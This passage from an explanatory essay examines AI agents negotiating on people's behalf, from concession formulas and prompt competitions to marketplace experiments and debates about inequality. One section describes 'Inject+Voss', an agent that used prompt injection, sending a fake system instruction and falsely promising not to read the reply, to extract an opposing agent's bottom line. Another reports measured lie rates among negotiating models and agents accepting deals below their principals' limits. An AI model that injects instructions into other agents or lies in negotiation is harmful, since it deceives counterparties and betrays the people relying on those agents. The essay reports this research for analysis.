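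The filter can't fully explain the gain, though. About as many AI-assisted trades went through in the Advisor games as in the Delegate games, and they were nearly as valuable. The larger difference was in the trades people proposed without help, which averaged 3.1 in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a spillover, in which the Delegates' good offers improved the whole market, but similar offers went through in the Advisor games without the same effect. Groups with Delegates also scored higher (about 0.62) than the same AI did in simulations where it played every seat (0.595). If the gain came from removing people, removing them completely should have done at least as well. The estimate for the Delegate may be too high.

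Time pressure is another possible cause. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. Players with an Advisor had to read and weigh its advice in the time left, while those with a Delegate had nothing more to do. An Advisor might do better if people could think about the dispute overnight.

The experiment also leaves open whether the Delegates were faithful. By Jarrett and colleagues' standard they were not, since people would have proposed even swaps more often. If preferring even swaps is just a poor strategy, the players should be glad their Delegates dropped it. But some people may care about fairness for its own sake, and a game that rewards only chips doesn't measure that. Ana might want to split the cost of the fence evenly because that is what neighbours do. A representative that got Ben to pay more would save her money but might embarrass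 her the next time they met.

### What a briefing leaves out

People also form some of their preferences during an argument. Ana might tell her representative that she wants silence after ten, and then learn from Ben that he works evenings and has no other time to practise. She might then soften her position, or find his excuse irritating and harden it. A representative briefed beforehand has to guess which. If it sticks to her instructions, it may not do what she would have done in the conversation. The problem is worse for a question like the street closure, where discussion is partly meant to give residents a chance to change their minds.

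Ana may also not want to tell an AI everything. Suppose she is planning to move away next year, so her real points are 85 for music, 5 for the fence and 10 for parking. She keeps the move to herself because she does not know who might read the conversation, and her representative works with the old figures of 60, 30 and 10. It would treat giving up a third of the quiet to raise her share of the fence from one third to the whole as an even trade, since both are worth 20 points on its figures. On her real points, she would lose 28 and gain about 3. She has less reason to hide the move from her own representative than from a mediator who also serves Ben, but she may still not mention it.

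A longer interview would fill some of these gaps, and it need not be very long if there are only a few known options. An agent can rank ten books for a person by asking at most 22 well-chosen questions about which of two books she prefers. At ten seconds each, that takes less than four minutes, so in principle a five-minute chat could recover her whole ranking. But she has to know in advance which books will be on offer, and ranking a hundred books could take more than 500 questions, or about an hour and a half. A general chat about taste is much quicker because the agent guesses the rest. A longer chat also gives an AI that tends to agree with its user more chances to talk her into a firmer position than she started with.

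Under the outcome standard, Ana's representative could save her time and effort by asking only questions whose answers could change the deal. It needs to know which issue she would give up first, but not whether she gives music 60 points or 65 if both figures lead to the same swap. It could also start with a short briefing and come back to her when Ben makes an offer that the briefing does not cover. Each return takes some of the time and effort she hoped to save, and if it consults her about every offer, it has become an Advisor.

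### Human agents get short briefings too

Defenders of AI representatives can reply that people already delegate important decisions after very little discussion. A client may spend an hour with a lawyer before the lawyer opens settlement talks, and a house seller may give an estate agent little more than a minimum price. By that standard, a five-minute chat about books is not unusually short. The 61% figure is fairly compared with the score a colleague would get after the same chat, and there is no reason to expect that score to be close to 100%.

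The reply works well when the principal's aims are simple enough to state briefly. A minimum price fits in one sentence, and the values in Zhu and colleagues' game fit on a card. It works less well for the street closure, where residents may disagree about what is fair and a short list of instructions would leave out most of their reasons.

Human agents also have ways to recover from a poor briefing. A lawyer who is unsure can call the client, may have handled the client's affairs for years, and normally needs the client's approval before settling. An AI representative could have similar safeguards. Zhu and colleagues suggest delegation with a "veto window", in which the AI acts alone but its user has a limited time to stop it. This would let the AI propose trades that Ana would never have thought of, while she could still reject them.

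A veto protects her only against bad deals that she can recognise. She would probably reject the 25-point swap. But if her representative brought her an even split of every issue, worth 50 points, she might well accept it. She had never mentioned how little she used the parking space, so her representative would have missed a deal worth 70 points, and she would not know.

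## What happens when people's AI representatives bargain with each other?

Even a well-briefed representative has to negotiate with an agent that represents someone else. The success of Ana's agent depends on whether the two agents reach a deal, how large the joint gain is, and how they divide it. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Researchers have tested such agents mostly on sales, and sometimes on leases, job offers and business contracts. None of the main experiments involved a quarrel between two people who already resented each other. We can therefore learn little about Ana and Ben from experiments on haggling over a price, though experiments on negotiating several issues at once are closer to their situation.

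### Negotiators that followed a formula

Automated negotiation is older than language models. In the standard design, two programs take turns offering complete packages until one accepts or they run out of rounds. Each program has a utility function, which scores any package for its principal. Ana's division of 100 points is a simple example. Each program also needs a rule for how quickly to lower its demands.

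Faratin, Sierra and Jennings proposed a widely used family of rules in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998). One of them measures how far a negotiator has conceded by round *t* out of *T*:

*α*(*t*) = *κ* + (1 − *κ*)(*t*/*T*)^(1/*β*)

When *α* is 0, the negotiator demands its best outcome, and when *α* is 1, it has conceded as far as its limit. The constant *κ* sets how much it concedes in its opening offer, and *β* sets the shape of the curve. A negotiator with *β* below 1 concedes little until near the deadline, while one with *β* above 1 makes most of its concessions early. Faratin and his co-authors applied the curve to each issue separately, but many later programs apply it to the total score.

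Suppose Ana's program has ten rounds, with *κ* at 0 and *β* at ½. Her best outcome is worth 100 points and her walk-away value is 40. In round 5, *α* is (5/10)² = 0.25, so the program gives up a quarter of the 60 points in between and asks for a package worth 85. With *β* at 2, it would ask for only about 58 in that round.

Many packages are worth 85 points to Ana. She could take all the quiet, the parking space and half of the fence points, leaving Ben with 15 points. Or she could take all the quiet and five sixths of the fence points and let Ben have the parking, leaving him with 55. Ben would refuse the 15 points because he gets 40 without a deal, but he might accept the 55. To find the better package, Ana's program needs a model of its opponent, usually an estimate of Ben's priorities based on his offers so far. If he keeps demanding the parking space while his position on music changes,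 the parking probably matters more to him.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has pitted programs like these against each other since 2010. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard platform for comparing strategies in multi-issue bargaining, with utility functions fixed in advance. The competition therefore tests how well a program makes offers, accepts them and learns about its opponent, but not whether its utility function matches what a real person wants.

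### From formulas to written instructions

A language model can negotiate without a formula. Ana can tell it to be firm about noise and flexible about parking, and it will choose the offers and write the messages. Someone who would never choose a value for *β* can therefore use an automated negotiator.

It also removes some guarantees. A program with a minimum of 40 points written into its code cannot accept a package worth 35. A language model may miscalculate what the package is worth, or a persistent opponent may persuade it to accept less than the minimum. The other side could also use its messages to attack the model, because the model reads them the same way it reads its instructions.

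Language models don't necessarily concede more sensibly than the old programs, either. *LLM Rationalis?* compared the offers of people and four language models, including when one side had more power. People adjusted to the situation and to their opponent, while the models opened at the extremes of the possible range and moved toward fixed points regardless of how strong their position was.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of written instructions, an international competition whose results later appeared in PNAS. The 278 contestants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for negotiating agents and refined them in a practice environment. The agents then played 180,098 negotiations against each other. Some were about the price of a table or a chair, and others were about a rental or job contract, where joint gains were possible.

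### Warm agents reach more deals

The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score every prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly, sympathetic and sociable) and on dominance (being assertive, firm and forceful). A prompt could score high on both.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Apparently less often |
| Own result, counting impasses | Better on prices and contracts | Better on prices |
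| Own result, deals only | Fewer points on contracts | Better on prices and contracts |
| Value created on contracts, counting impasses | More | No clear effect |
| Value created on contracts, deals only | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents came out ahead because they avoided impasses, although many contestants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. When warm agents did reach a deal on a contract, they got slightly worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms but weaker results overall, which Vaccaro and colleagues attribute to a tendency to cause impasses. However, they found a significant effect of dominance only on claiming value, so the link between dominance and impasse is less certain than the link between warmth and agreement.

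Whether a warm representative is the better choice for Ana depends on what she gets from an impasse. Suppose a warm representative reaches a deal nine times in ten and gets her 60 points each time, while a dominant one reaches a deal seven times in ten and gets her 70. If an impasse were worth nothing to her, the warm one would average 54 points and the dominant one 49. But Ana gets 40 points by walking away, so the averages are 58 and 61, and the dominant one is better. The competition's averages don't show which of these cases applies in a particular dispute.

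The contestants also chose their own prompts, so warmth was not randomly assigned. People who asked for a warm agent may have written better instructions in other ways. The competition's rankings also rewarded leaving the opponent satisfied, which gave contestants a reason to be warm that Ana's representative might not have.

Two of the entries illustrate the pattern. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was instructed to build rapport above all else, and then to use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on every measure, though Ben might be less pleased with his deal if he could read those instructions.

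In other experiments, language models usually agreed when a worthwhile deal existed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 supply-contract negotiations. In Bergemann and colleagues' sales, models closed 86% to 98% of the possible deals, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling.

### When no deal would have been better

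*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an early study of AI agents that bought and sold for consumers, warned that model errors could cause real financial losses. In one example from this research, described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

Bergemann and colleagues measured such errors more systematically. They had five models from 2025 conduct 15,000 negotiations over products from Craigslist and Amazon. In a third of these, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal would have hurt at least one of them. On average, buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of these cases, and sellers in at most 2.3%.

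Weak agents broke their limits more often than average when they faced strong opponents. When the buyer was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of the impossible cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. As a buyer, o3 almost never broke its own limit. All the agents had detailed instructions to check each price against their limits before deciding, so agents with less detailed instructions might do worse.

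The problem persists in newer models. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9% of bargaining games when it had no specific information about its opponent's limit, but never when it had the exact limit. This is strange, because it had its own limit in both cases, which was all it needed to reject the offer.

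If the principal's limit is a number, such as a budget of $500, a few lines of ordinary code could block these deals, as the older programs did. Ana would first have to put all three of her issues on one scale to get such a number.

### Stronger agents get better prices

*Project Deal*, a marketplace experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, used unequal agents to represent real people. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The employees could not intervene once trading began. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some purchases were odd, including a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

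Anthropic ran three other versions of the market in parallel. In two of the four markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer both times. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

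The participants did not seem to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku deals. They saw the results of all four markets before learning which one was real. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

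That comparison is too small to show that people could not tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. Participants may also have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars. The fairness ratings are more worrying because they suggest that someone with a weak agent may consider a poor price fair.

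Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices, which fits the finding from Project Swap that models mattered more than instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. In the MIT competition, by contrast, differences between prompts went along with large differences in results. The MIT contestants had days to test and refine detailed instructions, whereas the Anthropic employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes. Anthropic also had far fewer negotiations to analyse, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

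In the earlier consumer study, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than they would have against an equally capable agent, Stanford HAI reports. Bergemann and colleagues found much larger differences, but they measured the share of the available gain that each side captured. The available gain is the difference between the seller's minimum price and the buyer's maximum.

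| Model | Share of gain as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

These figures cover only the negotiations in which a worthwhile deal was possible. The seller always named the first price, which helps explain why sellers usually did better. Even when o3 bargained with itself, the seller took 68% of the gain.

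As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded faster than any of them. With a cost of $100, it would typically ask for $304 and, at its average rate of concession, drop to about $192 in its next offer. These quick concessions may explain why its high opening price did not lead to the impasses that dominant agents seemed to cause in the MIT competition.

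Conceding quickly did not guarantee a deal. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, negotiated for the fewest rounds and captured the smallest share, but it still closed the fewest deals.

Training can make an agent bargain too hard or settle too easily. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate a stronger negotiator, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but made them close fewer deals. They then trained the models further by rewarding the results of negotiations against GPT-4.1. The models closed more deals again but lost some of the share they had gained. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, and an agent trained this way could be too eager to settle on Ana's behalf.

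Project Deal and the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues covered only sales. Every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer, and in Project Deal a seller who disliked an offer could wait for another buyer. Ana can't look for another neighbour, but she and Ben can both gain if each gives way on issues that matter less to them in return for ones that matter more. A weaker representative might therefore still get her a deal well above her walk-away value.

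### Lies and tricks

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on cases from a business-school negotiation course and examined both how they behaved and what they won. In contests between different models, Grok 4 had a lie rate of about 11%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share.

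Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of lying was 50% when it negotiated only price and 23% when it negotiated several issues. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that an agent negotiating only price has little to argue with except claims about costs or rival offers, which the other side cannot check. Agents might use the same tactics in a dispute over a sum of money, even if the people they represent would not lie to each other in person.

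"Inject+Voss," one of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition, used prompt injection, a trick that would probably not work on a person. Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in text that another AI is only supposed to read. Inject+Voss sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, ranging from the opponent's opening position to its best and final one. Inject+Voss falsely promised in the message that it would not see the answers. When the opponent later proposed anything worse than that final offer, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?"

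Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which hurt its overall standing in the competition. But that would be little comfort to Ana if Ben's representative used the same tactic on hers. Her representative would have revealed her limit, and the dissatisfied party would be that software, which might never tell her what had happened.

### Finding the trade

The experiments with several issues are more relevant to the neighbours. In one *PieArena* case, an employer and a job candidate negotiated a package of terms. Zhu, Cui and colleagues scored the joint gain out of a maximum of 1, and 23 pairs of business students averaged 0.874. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, significantly better than the students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.800 and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.754, both significantly worse than the students.

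The researchers then had each model work out what the other side probably wanted, then set a goal and tactics for the round, before writing each message. This is much like the older programs' opponent model, but written in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 0.903 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.860, and no model remained significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 barely changed, perhaps because it was already doing something similar unprompted.

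Preparation also helped in the MIT competition. NegoMate, the overall winner, had instructions to analyse its role, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before negotiating. Vaccaro and colleagues found that an agent with this approach earned the most points for itself in the contract negotiations. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and left its opponents more satisfied than almost any other agent.

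GPT-5 also negotiated directly against business students who had nearly finished a negotiation course. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60% of the available gain. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 54%, which was not significantly different from an even split, but they had just been coached on that kind of bargaining. People without an AI representative may therefore be at a greater disadvantage when negotiating a price than when negotiating several issues together, though the coaching makes the two results hard to compare.

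The high scores for joint gain came from bargaining between two copies of the same model. Copies may find a trade more easily than models from different companies because they tend to reason in similar ways. Both sides were also given their preferences as scores, which a representative with only a short briefing would not have.

### Should the agents see each other's priorities?

If Ana's and Ben's representatives knew each other's exact points, they could find the best trade more easily, but they could also exploit what they knew. Erdogan and colleagues tested both effects with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In most tests, copies of the same model played each other.

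In a trading game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. Each agent knew its own values. Depending on the condition, it also knew either how the other agent ranked the goods or exactly how much the other agent valued each one. In an auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussion. Matched pairs then traded under the same rule as in the sealed-price procedure for the parking space. The table gives the share of the maximum total gain that the agents achieved.

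| Game and model | Knew the order only | Knew exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In the trading game, exact values helped the models that had been missing good trades. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 were already finding nearly all the good trades, and the extra information mainly led them to make greedier demands.

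In the neighbours' dispute, a representative that demands more for its own side can shrink the total. Suppose the two representatives are close to the deal worth 70 points to each side when Ana's representative learns that Ben values the parking space at 50 points and would accept any deal worth more than 40. It then demands the whole fence and the parking space one day in ten. Ana would get 91 points and Ben 45, which he should still accept, but the total would fall from 140 to 136. Erdogan and colleagues call such offers extractive. In markets that gave the second agent the better opportunity to make them, GPT-6 Sol's extractive offers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation when it knew exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

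The auction failed because both sides became greedy at once. If Ana knows that Ben would pay $900 for the parking space, she might ask for $850, and if Ben knows that she would take $300, he might offer $350. Her price is then higher than his, and the auction doesn't let them revise their prices, so they miss a sale that would have gained them $600 between them.

When two agents bargained over a single price by exchanging messages, knowing each other's exact limits could make agreement more likely but the deal more lopsided. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate was 70% when each side knew only whether a profitable deal existed, and 93% when each knew the other's limit. The average balance score of its deals, where 1 is an even split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If every deal had been equally unbalanced, those scores would correspond to splits of about 70–30 and 94–6. Longer conversations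 usually helped. When the limits were known, Claude Opus 5.5's balance score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

The agents had more reason to share what they knew when trades were more complicated. When they had ten goods to exchange instead of two, sharing exact values improved results for nine of the ten models and made little difference for GPT-6 Sol. These markets were artificial, but a dispute over many issues may also benefit more from a full exchange of priorities than a dispute over two or three.

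Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the exact values to a mediator told to maximise the total gain. Both agents could still refuse its proposals. The results were close to the best possible, even though agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better without exact values. But the mediator received the true values automatically, so it did not have to persuade anyone to reveal them. A mediator told only to maximise the total gain would also have no reason to prefer 70 points for each neighbour to 90 for Ana and 50 for Ben, since both total 140.

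## Would a representative for everyone even out power?

A stronger agent tends to get a better price for the person it represents, but a weak agent may still be far better than none. Suppose a landlord charges a tenant $200 for damage she did not cause. The landlord has a management company to handle disputes. The tenant would have to spend several evenings writing letters, or pay a lawyer more than $200, so she gives in. A free AI representative would help her much more than it would help the landlord, because he already has the management company.

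Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, cite some evidence of a levelling effect in the workplace, from studies in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff. They add that those staff used AI as a tool, and that the effect might not last once agents do the whole job.

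### If bargaining cost almost nothing

Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most ambitious version of the hopeful case. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were easy. Suppose quiet nights are worth $60 a month to Ana, and playing late is worth $20 a month to Ben. If Ben has the right to play, Ana can pay him something between $20 and $60 to stop, and both are better off. If Ana has the right to quiet, Ben won't offer enough to change her mind, so the nights end up quiet either way. But hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $60 a month, and such deals often fail to happen because of transaction costs, meaning the time and money it takes to find the people affected, agree on terms and enforce them.

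Krier thinks agents might do for pennies what now costs $10,000 in legal fees. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by economists, similarly predicts that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs. In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent either pays a fee to residents who want to avoid diesel fumes or takes another route. In another, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting a factory's extra pollution. Such coalitions are the most attractive part of his case, since people with little power individually often stay that way only because organising is so much work.

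Easier bargaining doesn't settle who should pay whom, though. Ana is better off if she starts with the right to quiet than if she has to buy it from Ben. If she has only $15 a month to spare, she can't buy it, even though she wouldn't sell it for less than $60 if she already had it. Krier accepts this. He leaves the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and relies on the state to enforce the deals.

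A harder problem is that people bluff even when communicating takes no effort. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on trade comes from private information, so easier communication doesn't remove it. Krier has a proposal for groups, such as three homeowners whose consent a developer needs and who would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. Each owner privately enters a minimum, and software makes the developer a single offer at a common price. Krier says that owners do best by entering their true minimums, because padding a number does not raise the owner's payment.

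An owner can still gain by overstating her minimum price. If every owner has to agree to a common price, it must be at least the highest minimum, so the developer pays each of the three owners $30,000, or $90,000 in all. Suppose the owner who wanted $30,000 claims to want $45,000, which raises the total to $135,000. If the building is worth $150,000 to the developer, he will still pay, and she gains $15,000. She is taking a risk, because she may not know his limit. Krier would discourage such claims by taxing people on the prices they name or by reducing the voting weight of those who keep naming absurd ones.

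*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar obstacle in a model of companies that automate too much. Even if negotiation costs nothing, each company still does better by automating more, whatever the others do. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found in an early test that language-model agents bargaining and writing contracts with each other performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions.

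One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful. Now that AI can write a tailored job application in seconds, employers learn less from an application about how much the applicant wants the job. Similarly, if Ana has to spend an evening writing a complaint, Ben can infer that the noise really bothers her. He would learn much less from the tenth complaint her agent sent that week.

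### Companies get representatives too

Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everybody a loyal AI representative would help at the margin but would not solve gradual disempowerment. This is the worry that most people will slowly lose their influence as AI takes over the work that made them valuable to companies and governments.

Kulveit first asks whether companies and states get representatives too. It would be strange if they didn't, given how much they spend on AI, and if they do, they can buy more computation than ordinary people can. A large company can already hire better lawyers than its opponent, but today both sides depend on human brains, and an ordinary person or their lawyer can sometimes outwit the best person the company has. Kulveit expects that to change when one side has a small, cheap model and the other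 runs the best model available for as long as it likes.

Limiting companies to agents of the same quality might not be enough. A company could run many agents that share information and follow one plan because they all serve the company, while the agents of a thousand customers serve people with different aims. Kulveit also thinks AI removes a weakness of large organisations, which currently lose information because they have to spread their thinking across many employees.

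He presents these as bets, and says that his group had to scale back its own experiments on bargaining between unequal AIs for lack of money. Later experiments found that stronger models have an advantage, which is consistent with his view. But they don't show how far the advantage grows as one side keeps spending, which Kulveit's argument depends on. In a dispute as small as Ana and Ben's, there may not be much left to find once both agents have spotted the swap of music for parking, but there is more to find in a lawsuit with a million documents. Sharp and colleagues make the related point that a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes if the gains from better ones taper off.

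Even equal agents wouldn't guarantee equal results. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical representatives, which evenly split whatever a deal adds beyond what the two neighbours would get by walking away. If each can walk away with 40 points, a deal worth 140 points gives each of them 70. If Ben finds somewhere else to park and can walk away with 60, the same deal gives Ana 60 points and Ben 80, and Ana pays for the whole fence. Her agent could counter this by improving her alternative, perhaps by preparing a noise complaint that the city would take seriously, but it couldn't find her another parking space if there are none.

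### Replies to Kulveit

Several readers replied to *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. One had proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, adjusted to that citizen's values. The AIs would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. This reader agreed with Kulveit about an open market. Wealthy people would buy more and faster agents, and reckless people would supervise theirs less, so the reader wanted the government to ban private competition between agents.

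Another reader replied that companies would not have this advantage to themselves, because personal representatives can coordinate too. If the people they represent share enough values, the representatives could organise much better than people do now, as in Krier's coalition of residents. This seems most plausible when everyone wants roughly the same thing, such as less smoke from one factory, and least plausible on a question like the street closure, where the residents oppose each other.

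A third reply was that the richest people's lead would grow even if only individuals had AI advisers and all the advisers were equally intelligent, because the richest could still use strategies that need a lot of money to start with.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose recommendation Kulveit mentions, is more optimistic. The proposals discussed in *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* assume that giving people loyal AIs to help them use the power they already have would mostly solve the problem. A sceptic there asked what a worker replaced by robots would have left to bargain with. A representative can help someone make good use of a vote, some savings or a legal right, but it can't do much for someone who has none of these. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

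### Who would provide the agents?

Krier suggests giving basic agents to people who cannot afford one, like public defenders, or giving people vouchers and computing credits to spend on an agent of their choice. He would be generous with credits for matters such as health care and democratic decisions, but not for disputes over garage parking, so Ana and Ben might have to pay for their own agents.

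Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger idea, universal basic agency, under which everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better ones. They leave open whether governments should run these agents or subsidise private ones, and warn that a single government provider could lock people in and weaken competition. A state-run agent also has a conflict of interest when the dispute is with the government, so a citizen appealing a benefits decision could reasonably doubt its loyalty. The sceptic in the Greenblatt discussion feared that a government could demand loyalty to its laws first and then rewrite them.

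In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose that governments fund open models and affordable computing power so that people don't have to depend on agents controlled by the large internet platforms. They also suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. That could work for someone buying a used bicycle, who can choose among many sellers, but it is little use to a tenant or to Ana, because the tenant can't switch to another landlord and Ana has to deal with Ben.

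Even a good agent needs access to platforms, which can use their terms of service and technical barriers to keep users' agents out. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over this issue. Pattison and colleagues want a strong presumption that a user's agent may do whatever the user may do on a site. They describe their proposal as close to Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which he released as a discussion draft in June 2026.

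### The contest over which agent to send

Even when everyone can choose freely among good agents, their choices can leave both sides worse off, as Madmon and Tennenholtz show in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their example, two parties negotiate a contract through agents. If the parties are the neighbours, Ana and Ben, then Ana chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. Ben has the same choice and can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell of the table gives Ana's payoff and then Ben's, after the cost of their agents.

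| | Ana: strong | Ana: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Ben: strong, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Ben: cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Ben: strong, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Ben: cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Ana does best with the cheap model and Ben does best with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other chooses, so they end with 3.90 each. Both would do better if they used strong models and no tool, with Ana getting 3.91 and Ben 4.23. That arrangement wouldn't hold without a binding promise, because Ana could get 4.84 by switching to the cheap model.

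Under the example's formulas, the tool adds 0.24 to the value that the two sides divide but costs 0.91, so most of the spending on it is wasted. Ben buys it because it raises his share from 45% to 53%, which leaves him 0.05 better off and Ana 0.72 worse off. If a platform bans the tool, both still use cheap models, and Ana gets 4.62 and Ben gets 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47, but Ben loses slightly, so he has a reason to oppose it.

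Madmon and Tennenholtz call the example stylised, and a small change in the tool's price would change the result. If the tool cost 0.97 instead of 0.91, Ben wouldn't buy it and there would be nothing to ban. But giving everyone a representative could encourage the kind of spending shown in the example, where each side pays for an advantage over the other and the deal hardly improves.

They also tested the idea on data from GLEE, a set of economic games between language models. Two people each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and each person's payoff is the average that their model earned against the other person's model. If both choose freely, one picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting them to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raises the combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for following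 the recommendation, raises it by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

The bargaining data are real, but Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated how users would respond to these rules instead of testing them on actual users. The first rule also works only if the platform knows which model to exclude. If the outdated Gemini model stays on the list, the two sides could settle on it and do worse than with no rule. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses the same kind of data to show that releasing one new model can change which market rules a regulator would choose. A platform that allows only one company's models may also be benefiting that company.

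### Would sharing a mediator avoid the contest?

Madmon and Tennenholtz use "mediator" to mean whoever sets rules about which agents people may send. A neutral AI mediator between Ana and Ben would instead replace both agents. Neither neighbour could then gain by sending a better bargainer, and Ben would have no reason to buy a tool that only a bargainer could use.

Ben could still prepare a better case. His false report under Adjusted Winner benefited him at Ana's expense, even though the procedure was neutral. A capable AI could help him guess her priorities and decide what to report. If the mediator considered arguments instead of collecting points, the AI could choose his evidence and rehearse his answers with him. Some of this preparation would also help Ana, for example if it led him to mention that he works evenings. The rest, like the price tool, would mainly change who gets what.

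How much the contest shifts to preparation depends on the mediator's rule. The mediator in the revelation principle reproduces whatever deal two representatives would have reached, so if Ben's representative were strong and Ana's weak, it would reproduce their lopsided deal. To even out power, a mediator would have to bargain equally well for both. It could also ask both neighbours the same questions and check their claims itself, so that Ana would not need a skilled assistant to present her side.

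Kapoor and colleagues have a different objection to relying on one go-between. If two people can deal with each other only through a go-between that serves its own interests, both are subject to its arbitrary power, whereas two people with loyal representatives are not. A shared mediator could therefore make Ana and Ben more equal to each other while making both more dependent on the company that runs it.

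## How well does a shared AI mediate a dispute between two people?

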